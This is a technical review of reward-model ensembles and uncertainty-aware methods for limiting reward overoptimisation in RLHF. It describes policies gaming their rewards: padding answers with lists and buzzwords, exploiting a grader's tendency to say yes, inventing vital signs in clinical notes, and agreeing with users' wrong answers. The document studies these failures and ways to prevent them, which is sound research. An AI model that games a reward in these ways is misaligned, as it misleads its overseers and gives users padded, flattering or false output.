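Suppose five reward models give response A scores of 9, 4, 3, 3 and 1, and response B scores of 3, 3, 4, 3 and 2. The variance is 7.2 for A and 0.4 for B.

| Rule | Response A | Response B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 3 | A |
| Worst case | 1 | 2 | B |
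| Mean − 0.1 × variance | 3.28 | 2.96 | A |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.4 | 2.8 | B |

A has the higher mean only because the first model gives it a 9. The other four models give A an average of 2.75 and B an average of 3. The cautious rules choose B, which is the right choice if the 9 is a mistake but the wrong one if the first model detected a real strength that the others missed. The worst-case rule has no setting to tune, but a low score from any one model can rule out a response.

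The variance rule also depends on the units of the reward. Doubling every score doubles the means but quadruples the variances. With λ at 0.1, A then falls to 5.12 and B rises to 5.84, so the choice reverses. Subtracting the standard deviation instead avoids this.

### How much ensembles helped

Coste and colleagues used a chatbot with 1.4 billion parameters, a gold model with 7 billion and proxies that mostly had 44 million. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. Each ensemble had five reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model on the same data. The models differed only in the random starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples.

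When the proxies were used to choose the best of up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped labels, compared with the average single reward model. Selection by the worst case or the variance rule never showed overoptimisation, but selection by the mean did when labels were flipped.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. With PPO (proximal policy optimisation), then the standard algorithm for training chatbots on a reward model, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01, which did not noticeably lower the gold reward. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which considerably limited the chatbot's improvement.

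With flipped labels, Coste and colleagues found that the variance among the five models' scores grew about 2.5-fold during PPO training on the mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. Training on the mean had moved the policy towards responses that some models overrated, and the penalty probably worked by discouraging this. Four or five models were enough for most of the benefit.

These experiments favored ensembles in one respect, because the flips were random and could not give all five models a consistent bias of the kind real raters can have, such as a preference for long answers.

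### Why pretraining seeds matter

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles on human comparisons. The Google team pretrained five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes. The five differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. The team then fine-tuned each version five times with new seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A "pretrain ensemble" combined five models from different pretraining runs, and a "finetune ensemble" combined five from the same pretraining run.

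The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons, but they differed more when the team used them to select outputs or train policies. In one test, the team used reward models to pick the best of 64 summaries of a Reddit post, then used a larger reward model to judge whether that summary beat one from the starting policy. Among the 3-billion-parameter models, summaries picked by single reward models won 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for finetune ensembles and 90.0% for pretrain ensembles.

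The difference was larger in reinforcement learning with small reward models and a weak KL penalty. The table shows the average score the larger model gave to chatbots trained to be helpful using reward models with 220 million parameters and the mean rule.

| KL penalty | Single reward model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
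| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the choice of reward model makes little difference. Weakening the penalty to 0.05 worsens results with the single model but still improves them with the pretrain ensemble. At 0.025, results with all three are past their peak, but they have fallen much less with the pretrain ensemble.

Rescoring the selected summaries helps explain this. The 3-billion-parameter reward models scored their own best-of-64 picks at 2.88 on average. Models from other pretraining runs scored the same picks at 2.35, so about half a point was probably inflation. Models from the same pretraining run scored them at 2.63, which removed less than half of that inflation. Fine-tuning starts from the features a model learned in pretraining, and five models that start from the same features tend to make the same errors on an unfamiliar response.

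The rule for combining scores mattered less than the choice of members. The pretrain ensemble reached 90.0% with the mean, 89.5% with the mean minus one standard deviation, 88.9% with the median and 88.3% with the worst case. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, though the cautious rules did slightly better with smaller models on the Reddit task.

### The errors that all members shared

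Eisenstein and colleagues also found five habits that the chatbots picked up in training even with pretrain ensembles. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, but after training on the ensemble, about half of the chatbot's answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, because a summary with fewer claims can contain fewer mistakes.

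Every model in the ensemble scored these changes as improvements, so no rule could penalize them. In the example above, suppose that A is a list and all five models overrate lists by 3 points. The variance of A's scores stays the same, so its mean, its worst case and its mean minus any multiple of the variance all rise by 3, and A now wins under every rule in the table.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same direction. The model used to judge the chatbots can share this error. One of their judges was a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles. The same chatbots showed more overoptimisation when judged by PaLM 2, a separate language model that had not seen those comparisons. This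 is a reason to read Coste and colleagues' result, in which overoptimisation all but disappeared, as an upper estimate of what ensembles can do with real preferences.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

In 2024, Ramé and colleagues proposed weight-averaged reward models (WARM), which take less computation to run than an ensemble. Engineers fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained model, then average their weights into one network. That network computes one score per response, whereas the ensembles in *Helping or Herding?* computed five.

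For linear heads on a frozen embedding z, averaging the weights gives exactly the mean score, because the average of θₖᵀz is θ̄ᵀz. For whole networks the match is only approximate, and it depends on the models storing the same features in corresponding weights. Models from separate pretraining runs can store the same feature in different weights, and averaging would then scramble it. Eisenstein and colleagues note that researchers have used weight averaging only for models that share a pretraining run, which rules out the more useful diversity that comes from separate runs.

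*UMM-RM* (2025) credits weight averaging with making scores more reliable on unfamiliar responses. But the merged model gives response A a single score of about 4, which hides that the original scores ran from 1 to 9. A team using it can no longer subtract a penalty for disagreement or pick out doubtful responses for a person to check. Small heads and LoRA adapters also save compute, and they keep the separate scores. *UMM-RM* cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted overoptimisation better than linear heads. This fits the seed results, since each LoRA member can change the features as well as the final layer.

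### A theorem and its main assumption

A proof that ensembles reduce reward hacking came in 2026. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, consider a policy that maximises a proxy reward minus a KL penalty. They compare it with the policy that would result from the true reward r*. The loss in true reward is at most

C × (standard deviation of r*) × (root-mean-square error of the proxy),

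where both quantities refer to responses from the starting model, and C depends on the KL penalty. Now let the proxy be the mean of n reward models. If their errors are independent and average out to zero, the root-mean-square error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and so does the bound. Four times as many reward models halve it.

The theorem requires the reward models to have bounded scores and to be independent draws from some distribution, such as repeated training runs. It also requires the average score over that distribution to equal the true reward for every prompt and response.

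Training runs with different seeds can satisfy the first condition, but the second fails in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Averaging over every possible seed does not remove bias that the comparisons and the training method typically produce. If that bias overrates lists by b points, the ensemble's mean converges on r* + b as the ensemble grows, and the policy converges on the one that would be best if lists really were worth b points more. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave such systematic bias to future work. Their theorem therefore explains why ensembles help with accidental errors, but it covers only the mean, so it doesn't support either cautious rule.

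### How much error survives

Real ensembles fall somewhere between fully independent and fully shared errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the formula for this middle ground. If each of J members has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two members have an average correlation of ρ, then

variance of the mean's error = σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

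If σ² is 1, an ensemble of five members has a remaining variance of 0.2 when their errors are independent and 0.6 when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of members would leave a variance of 0.5.

Gao and colleagues work out a simple case in which the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings half a point of true reward on average. Combining their formula with Afrin and Shihab's shows that a five-member ensemble raises this to 0.83 points if the members' errors are independent, but only to 0.63 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Noise of this kind can slow the growth of the true reward but never reverse it. Since the gold reward did fall in their experiments, Gao and colleagues conclude that real proxies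 must also have other kinds of error.

Disagreement is a poor guide to the errors that remain. If the members have no constant differences in how they score a prompt, the expected variance among their scores is

σ² · (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

If the reward models' errors have mean zero, the same variance σ² and the same pairwise correlation, then the models' expected disagreement (the variance of their scores around the ensemble mean) and the variance of the mean's error add up to σ². With five models, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 cuts the disagreement from 0.8σ² to 0.08σ² and raises the variance of the mean's error from 0.2σ² to 0.92σ². A penalty on disagreement therefore shrinks as the errors become more correlated, even though the mean becomes less reliable.

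No method of combining the scores can identify the error that all members share. If a response's true quality were higher by some amount and every member's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would be the same. Afrin and Shihab conclude that distinguishing a good response from one that every member overrates requires an outside check or further assumptions.

The variance v of the error in the ensemble's mean reward also limits how far selection can exploit that error. If the errors have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, the highest-scoring of K responses is overrated by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from any error shared equally by all responses to the prompt. Halving v lets a team square K, say from 100 responses to 10,000, without raising the bound. On this account, an ensemble allows more optimisation but doesn't make unlimited optimisation safe.

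Afrin and Shihab tested six ways of using five learned judges to pick one of 32 attempts at each problem from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. About 37% of the test problems had a correct answer among the attempts. Averaging the judges' scores picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems. The other methods ranged from 7.5% to 10.8%, and none was clearly better or worse than averaging. The test could detect only large differences because the small model that wrote the attempts got just 3% of them right.

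### Four AI graders and one weakness

The members of an ensemble can also be general language models that grade answers. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K without using the correct answers. A grader read each solution and answered the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". When the model graded its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost as high as when it was trained on the correct answers.

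When training went on for much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions filled with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeated the final answer over and over. Rentschler and Roberts think this exploited acquiescence bias, a tendency to answer yes.

They then averaged the rewards from four graders: the model itself and fixed copies of Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral-Nemo. This smoothed the reward curve, but accuracy collapsed again while the joint reward rose. Three of these graders came from other developers, so the graders differed in much more than their random seeds.

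The averaging rule was not especially lenient either. If three graders give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the average of the logarithms is the same as if all four had given it 31%. One very low probability would have cut the policy's reward sharply, so the rising score fits the paper's observation that most of the graders accepted the bad solutions. However, one grader was the policy itself, which changed during training, and this may have made the group easier to fool than four fixed graders.

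A small amount of outside information helped more than the extra graders did. When Rentschler and Roberts used a single self-grader and included the correct answer in the grading prompt for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable. With 1%, it slipped only slightly. Afrin and Shihab's argument implies a need for this kind of outside check, although it is unusually easy to supply in mathematics.

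### What would make members err differently

Using models from different companies achieves less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, using 1,000 items each labelled by 100 people. The effective size of a panel of J judges with average error correlation ρ is the number of independent judges that would give the same variance, J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ). The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Better methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

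Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several possible sources of diversity, using judges that chose between two responses:

- **Another training seed** added only 0.11 to the effective size of a panel.
- **A different style of prompt** made no measurable difference to how far errors were shared on the main dataset.
- **A different provider** did little among the strongest models. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.42 across providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models.
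- **A different level of capability** helped most. Adding five small open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the effective size from 1.9 to 3.8.

Adding judges with more independent errors helps only if those judges are also accurate. The mixed panel of 11 was right 91.5% of the time, up from 90.0% for the six frontier judges, but a panel of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%. Those three made few errors, though their errors were the most strongly correlated of any group, at 0.56.

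These panels scored fixed responses. Training is a harsher test because it shifts the policy towards responses that the whole panel overrates, even if they were rare at the start. A panel that is 93% accurate on a benchmark could still fail as the four GSM8K graders did.

Separate pretraining runs are the best-tested source of diversity among reward models trained on human comparisons, but they cannot correct a bias in the comparisons. If raters prefer confident wording, every model that fits their choices well will learn to reward it. To avoid sharing this bias, the ensemble's members would have to learn from different evidence. One could learn from quick comparisons, another from raters who had time to check the facts, and a third from whether the user's problem was solved. None of these experiments tried such a mixture.

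Whatever the ensemble's members are, a team needs some answers it trusts to find out which errors they share. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to estimate each judge's accuracy and the correlations between judges' errors, and then to choose the voting rule for new data. When they applied this procedure to eight datasets on factual accuracy, it chose a plain majority vote every time.

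## Other ways to train on doubtful rewards

Ensembles need several reward models, but the most common protection against a doubtful reward involves no estimate of doubt at all. Engineers subtract a penalty for KL divergence, so that training maximises

(average score) − β × (KL divergence from the starting policy).

If r(y) is the score of response y and π₀ is the starting policy, the best policy under this rule gives y a probability proportional to

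π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

With β at 1, a 3-point lead in score multiplies a response's odds over its rival by 20. With β at 3, it multiplies them by only 2.7. The factor is the same whether the score is accurate or the reward model has overrated the response. The KL penalty therefore makes training more cautious without modelling the objective. It penalises a shift towards responses that resemble the training comparisons as much as an equal shift towards responses that resemble nothing in them.

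Wang and colleagues regard the KL penalty as a last resort, because it limits how far a policy can follow a wrong reward but doesn't correct the reward. They also note that some recent training runs for reasoning dropped it, since a large departure from the starting model can be an improvement. But the penalty needs only the starting model and one number, β, so a method that estimates which scores are doubtful is worth the extra work only if it beats a KL penalty with a well-chosen β.

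### A heavier penalty on uncertain scores

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, keep the KL penalty but multiply each response's part of it by the variance σ² of that response's score. Training then maximises the average of

r(y) − βσ²(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

Suppose two responses start out equally likely and both score 2, but the first score has a variance of 1 and the second has a variance of 4. A plain KL penalty leaves each response at 50%. With β at 1, the weighted penalty moves the first to 74% and the second to 26%.

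The paper gives the best policy as proportional to π₀ exp(r/βσ²). This can't be exactly right when variances differ, because adding a constant to every score would change that policy but not the ranking of policies under the objective. The exact solution is

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp( (r(y) − μ)/(βσ²(y)) − 1 ),

where the constant μ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response becomes more likely only if its score exceeds μ by more than βσ², so a doubtful response needs a higher score.

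For the main test, Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward models with 2 billion parameters on the same comparisons. They used the mean of the ten scores as the reward and the variance as σ². They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 80 times with each kind of penalty and scored the results with a larger reward model. Of the policies trained with the plain KL penalty, 29% scored below the starting model, compared with 5% of those trained with the weighted penalty. The average reward was 0.31 with the plain penalty and 0.34 with the weighted one, a difference that could be chance.

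Six further comparisons used Qwen and Mistral models. The share of bad runs fell by 12 to 29 percentage points in three of them and by 5 to 7 points in the other three, which is too little to distinguish from chance with 80 policies on each side. These six tests also favored the method, because the variances were correct by construction, whereas an ensemble's may not be. A language model gave each response a range of scores, training used a random score from that range, and the midpoint counted as the truth.

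Some of the benefit may come simply from a stronger penalty, since the weighted penalty in the paper's algorithm is heavier than the plain one where the variance is above 1. A larger β might also have prevented some of the bad runs.

### What GRPO does with an unreliable score

PPO usually trains a second network to predict how well the policy will do on a prompt, so that it can tell whether a response did better or worse than expected. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without this network. It draws a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each one with the rest:

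advantage of response i = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores. Four responses that score 5, 6, 7 and 8 get advantages from −1.34 to +1.34, and so do four that score 5.00, 5.01, 5.02 and 5.03. If the reward model is typically wrong by 0.1 points, the second group's ranking is mostly noise, yet it affects the policy as much as the first group's.

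*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse case. A user asks for a brief, practical tip, and the policy writes four responses. The reward model gives 8.0 to a short, useful response and 20.0 to a long one full of bold type and repeated buzzwords. The group mean is 9.0, so the padded response gets an advantage of +1.66 and the useful one gets −0.15.

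The other two responses must average 4. If the padded answer had also scored 4, the group mean would have been 5 and the good answer's advantage about +1.5. The padded answer's inflated score has therefore made the policy less likely to give its best answer.

### Down-weighting scores with wide ranges

Pan and colleagues' remedy starts with a reward model that predicts a set of quantiles instead of one score. The 90% quantile, for example, is the value that the true rating should fall below 90% of the time. If q is the prediction for quantile τ and r is the actual rating, the training loss is

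τ(r − q) if r is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − r) if r is below q.

For the 90% quantile, the loss is 0.9 when the model guesses one point too low and 0.1 when it guesses one point too high, so the model minimizes its average loss by predicting a value that 90% of ratings fall below. The median prediction serves as the reward.

The next step, conformal calibration, corrects the ranges using held-out responses, which the model has not trained on. The quantiles divide the rating scale into intervals that should be equally likely to contain the rating. For any given number of neighbouring intervals, Pan and colleagues use the narrowest run of that many. They count how many intervals the run needs to cover each held-out response's actual rating, then find the number that covers 90% of these responses and use it for every new one. The resulting range is wider where the quantiles are farther apart.

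The range contains the true rating at least 90% of the time, even if the quantiles are poor, as long as new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Policy training breaks this condition because it changes the responses. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift could make the ranges less reliable.

The last step changes the advantage. Dividing the width of a response's range by 1.64 gives its noise level σᵢ, which is twice what a bell curve would imply and so errs on the side of caution. Subtracting the group's average σᵢ² from the variance of its scores leaves an estimate s² of the real variation in quality. The new advantage is

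s²/(s² + σᵢ²) · (rᵢ − group mean)/s.

Suppose σᵢ is 12 for the padded answer and 1 for the other three. The padded answer's advantage falls from +1.66 to about +0.2, as intended. But the good answer's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to about −0.33, because the formula still subtracts the ordinary mean of 9, which the padded answer has inflated, and now divides by a smaller number. Weighting each score by 1/σᵢ² when computing the mean would lower it to about 5.4, below the good answer's score. As published, the remedy largely stops the policy from copying the padded answer but still discourages the good one.

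The experiments tested only the reward model. On three datasets, Pan and colleagues kept the half of the test responses that each method was most certain about and measured how much of the variation in their ratings the method's predictions explained.

| Dataset | Random half, no uncertainty estimate | Best competing method | Quantile and conformal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35.7% | 52.7% | 54.3% |
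| UltraFeedback | 56.3% | 77.0% | 79.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85.0% | 95.5% | 98.5% |

The improvement over the best competitor is small, and it could come from better predictions as well as better ranges. According to the abstract, the method reduces reward hacking, but the paper trains no policy and leaves testing this claim to future work.

### Advantages with the wrong sign

The good answer's problem was the sign of its advantage. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, build a method around such errors. They ask how much the last layer of the reward model would have to change to flip the sign of a response's advantage. The answer is

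Δᵢ = |Aᵢ| / ‖hᵢ − h̄‖,

where Aᵢ is the response's score minus the group mean, hᵢ is its embedding and h̄ is the group's average embedding. Training then multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δᵢ, where ε is the size of error to guard against. If a change smaller than ε could flip the sign, the multiplier is negative and the update reverses.

In the example above, Aᵢ is −1 for the good answer and +11 for the padded one. Suppose their embeddings are at distances of 2 and 10 from the group's average. Then Δᵢ is 0.5 for the good answer and 1.1 for the padded one. With ε at 0.6, their advantages become +0.2 and +5. The policy no longer moves away from the good answer, but it still learns mostly from the padded one. Pan and colleagues' weighting handles this second problem better.

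Adversarial policy optimisation (AdvPO), an older method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, also places the uncertainty in the reward model's last layer. It builds a matrix from the embeddings of the reward model's training data and uses it to define a region of plausible last-layer weights. The policy then trains against a pessimistic reward from that region. Like the Bayesian linear head's uncertainty, the region is widest for features that the comparisons didn't test.

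A team that downloads a reward model often doesn't have its training data. Ono and colleagues' method works without the data, but it treats every direction of error in the last layer as equally plausible, so it doesn't account for which features the comparisons covered. Even so, it had the highest win rate under a gold reward model in most of their tests on summarising and following instructions. The other methods tested included AdvPO, GRPO without division by the standard deviation, and an ensemble with a variance penalty.

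### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

A team can also choose the policy that holds up best under every plausible reward. What "best" means here makes a large practical difference. Let r̂ be the learned scores for all the possible responses to a prompt. Wang and colleagues count another set of scores s as plausible if its differences from r̂ add up to at most δ. The usual robust approach maximises worst-case value:

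max over π of min over s of Σ π(y)s(y).

Their alternative minimises worst-case regret, the shortfall from the best response under the same scores:

min over π of max over s of [ max s(y) − Σ π(y)s(y) ].

Suppose reply A scores 5, reply B scores 4 and δ is 2.

| Probability of A and B | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 3 | 1 |
| 75% and 25% | 3.25 | 0.75 |
| 50% and 50% | 3.5 | 1.5 |

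Value is lowest when the 2 points are subtracted from the reply the policy is more likely to give. A policy that maximises worst-case value therefore splits its probability evenly, as if A and B had the same score. Under the regret rule, an even split does poorly because A might really be worth 7. The best policy under that rule gives A 75% of the probability and B 25%.

Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks the responses correctly, the regret rule never gives a lower true value than the worst-case value rule, even if the model's scores are inaccurate. But overoptimisation happens largely because the reward model ranks some bad responses near the top, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

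In training, the regret rule becomes a bonus on top of each score:

δ · exp((r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((r̂ⱼ − δπⱼ)/τ),

where πᵢ is the policy's current probability of response i, and τ determines how far the bonus spreads beyond the top candidate. Because nobody can list every response, the algorithm estimates the bonus from a sampled group, after rescaling the group's probabilities to add up to 1. The rest of GRPO stays the same.

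The bonus is largest for responses that score well but that the policy rarely gives, so the policy continues to give several promising responses. A disagreement penalty instead steers the policy away from responses whose rewards are doubtful. The bonus method cannot identify those responses, because δ is the same for every response to a prompt. In the best version, δ grows with the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, so KL divergence serves as a rough measure of how wrong the reward may be rather than as a penalty.

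### A benchmark that ensembles lost

Wang and colleagues compared nine methods on a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters. They trained each policy on one reward signal and used a separate, larger reward model to supply the gold reward. The table gives the improvement over the starting model at each method's best point, averaged over five runs. The last column shows how much the training reward had risen by then.

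| Method | Peak gold reward | Training reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, full version | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Worst-case regret, simpler version | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |

The two methods missing from the table scored 0.96 and 0.87. One discourages responses unlike those in the preference data, and the other is a form of InfoRM.

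Maximising worst-case value did worse than ignoring the uncertainty, as the example with A and B suggests. But the choice of regret over value doesn't explain all of the best method's advantage. The simpler version, which gives the whole bonus to one response in each group, did worse than plain GRPO. The full version spreads the bonus and lets δ grow. Wang and colleagues chose its settings by trying a range and checking the results with the gold reward model.

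The benchmark is also small. The responses had at most 128 tokens, and a reward model judged them instead of a person. The training reward model agreed with this judge on 85.7% of pairs. When Wang and colleagues used a reward model that agreed on 95.2%, most of the methods did about equally well. None of the runs had a KL penalty, so the results don't show whether the regret method would beat GRPO with a well-chosen penalty.

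The ensembles' poor results seem to contradict the experiments by Coste, Eisenstein and their colleagues, where ensembles beat single reward models. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it may arise because their ensemble members were weaker than the single model, and averaging can't make up for what all five fail to capture in the text. The earlier studies compared an ensemble with single models of the same kind. Here, GRPO and PPO trained on a reward model with 184 million parameters, which its developers had already tuned before Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it further. The five ensemble members started from smaller general-purpose language models, such as MiniLM and DistilBERT, and were trained for one pass through the comparisons.

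The missing KL penalty may also have hurt the ensembles, since the cautious rules in Coste and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs stopped overoptimisation only with a small one. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about an ensemble of five strong reward models. Its results still suggest that a team with a fixed budget should try one good reward model before five cheap ones.

### Caution when picking a response

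A system that uses best-of-n selection can be cautious without any further training of the policy. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty for unfamiliar responses. They take the features that the reward model computes internally for a response, and train a smaller network to predict those features on ordinary responses from the chatbot. The smaller network's error is low on responses like these and higher on unusual ones. The system then picks the response with the highest

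score − λ × (squared prediction error).

Researchers in reinforcement learning had long used the same kind of error as a bonus, to make agents explore unfamiliar situations.

Yu and colleagues sampled up to 512 responses per problem from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the smaller network only on GSM8K problems, so the other two tests measure how well the penalty transfers to new kinds of problem. The table shows the share of correct answers when the system chose from all 512 responses.

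| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

The gain of almost 10 points on GSM8K overstates the value of the penalty, because a team could have avoided much of the decline by drawing fewer responses. Drawing fewer responses is the sampling equivalent of a stronger KL penalty, and it also needs no model of the objective. The reward model alone reached 79.3% at its best number of responses, and the combination peaked at 82.6%, so the advantage over drawing fewer responses is about 3 points. The paper's figure of 15.5% compares the combination's peak with the reward model's result at 512 responses.

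On the two harder tests, the system did better without the reward model's scores. The penalty favours typical responses and does not measure quality. In an example from the paper, the reward model's top-ranked response out of 1,000 was a long, wrong answer that did not follow the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th. On another problem, the penalty helped a short, correct answer in the right format rise from 976th to first. Some of the gain may therefore come from favouring the expected format.

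The smaller network also must not predict too accurately. Versions with about half the prediction error picked fewer correct answers, because they also predicted the features of unusual responses well. Replacing the reward model's features with those of a random network removed most of the benefit. Even the best version detects only unfamiliarity, so a flattering answer in ordinary language would get little or no penalty.

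### Labelling what the judge would get wrong

All these methods leave the reward's errors in place and try to limit the damage. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) instead uses uncertainty about the reward to decide which outputs an expert should check before training starts. In its setting, an AI judge supplies the reward, and a team can obtain a few expert labels to correct it.

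Teams often label typical outputs from the current model. This works badly if the judge overrates something the model rarely does, because a small sample may contain no examples of it. Training against the judge then makes the fault common.

The paper's method, envelope sampling, treats every reward within a set distance of the judge's scores as a possible objective. Training on each of these rewards, with a KL penalty, would produce a different model. The envelope gives each output the highest probability any of these models would give it, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Expert labels on a sample from the envelope therefore cover the outputs that training might make common.

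The calculation doesn't require training all those models. If p is the probability of an output under a model trained on the uncorrected judge, its weight in the envelope is

p / (p + (1 − p)e^(−σ/β)),

where σ is the largest error that the team allows for in the judge's score of that output. Suppose σ/β is 3 and there are two possible outputs, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. The envelope samples them 59% and 41% of the time. This extra weight on less likely outputs matters when the judge overrates several faults to different degrees, since the most overrated fault would otherwise take up most of the labels.

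Dandapanthula and colleagues tested the method on a model that writes clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge scored notes for completeness and gave credit for recorded vital signs, so it overrated notes with invented ones. A stronger language model, standing in for a physician, labelled eight notes, and another model used those labels to rewrite the judge's rubric. The revised rubric then supplied the reward for training.

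| | Before training | Labels on typical notes | Labels on envelope notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Quality according to the stronger model | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |

Choosing the right eight notes prevented the harm, but training barely raised quality above its starting point.

The second experiment was simpler and allowed exact calculations. A model answered trivia questions after the user had said they believed a wrong answer, and it could give only the correct answer or the user's. Before training, it chose the user's answer 3.1% of the time. The judge rewarded agreement with the user, and training on its rewards raised the error rate to 37.7%. With 256 labels on the model's typical answers, the error rate was still above 33%, because 97% of those answers were correct. With 256 labels on answers drawn from the envelope,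 it fell to 2.1%. Labelling every possible answer at least once took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the original model.

The theory assumes that the true reward lies within the chosen distance of the judge's scores, which a team usually can't verify. The trivia experiment also assumed perfect labels. It still shows a limit of KL penalties, because a very strong one would have held the error rate near the original 3.1%, while the labels gave training the information to go lower.

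## Asking people, in training and in use

In envelope sampling, experts label outputs that training could make common. Another approach uses the reward model's uncertainty to decide what to ask people. This could save a lot of time, because human judgement is slow. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, calculate that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take one person more than four years of full-time work.

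### Choosing which comparisons to label

In ordinary RLHF, engineers randomly choose which pairs of responses raters compare, while in active learning an algorithm chooses them. The simplest rule is to choose pairs where the predicted preference is closest to 50%. But a prediction of 50% may mean only that people are evenly split, in which case another label teaches the model very little.

Expected information gain, the rule that Mindermann and colleagues' program used to question a designer, allows for this. If p_k is the probability that ensemble member k gives to the first response winning, and p̄ is the average of these, the gain is

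H(p̄) − average of H(p_k), with H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The gain is zero when two reward models both predict 50%, and 0.53 bits when one predicts 10% and the other 90%. Picking the pair with the largest variance in p_k takes less compute and has much the same effect.

Both rules look for disagreement, whether or not settling it would improve the chatbot. Suppose two reward models score four replies:

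| Reply | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | −2 | −4 |
| D | −4 | −2 |

The models disagree most over C and D, where Model 1 gives C an 88% chance of winning and Model 2 gives it 12%. But nobody would send either reply, so asking people to compare them doesn't directly help choose the best one. Double Thompson sampling selects A and B for comparison instead. It draws one ensemble member at random and takes the reply that member ranks highest, then keeps drawing members until one ranks a different reply highest. Each reply in the pair therefore has some chance of being the best.

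### No saving at first, then a tenfold one

Gleave and Irving tested active learning on real human comparisons of summaries. They fine-tuned an ensemble from one language model with 417 million parameters, giving each member a new final layer and its own resample of the data. The algorithm chose one comparison to label from each batch of 16 existing comparisons, up to a total of 4,096 labels. They tried picking the least certain prediction, picking the largest variance, and a form of Thompson sampling, but none of these methods beat random choice.

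To find out why, they trained a model on all the human data and used its predictions as the true preferences. The ensemble's disagreement was only weakly related to its actual error, with a rank correlation of at most 0.36. They suspected the ensemble's members were too alike because all of them shared a pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues' later results with different pretraining seeds support this.

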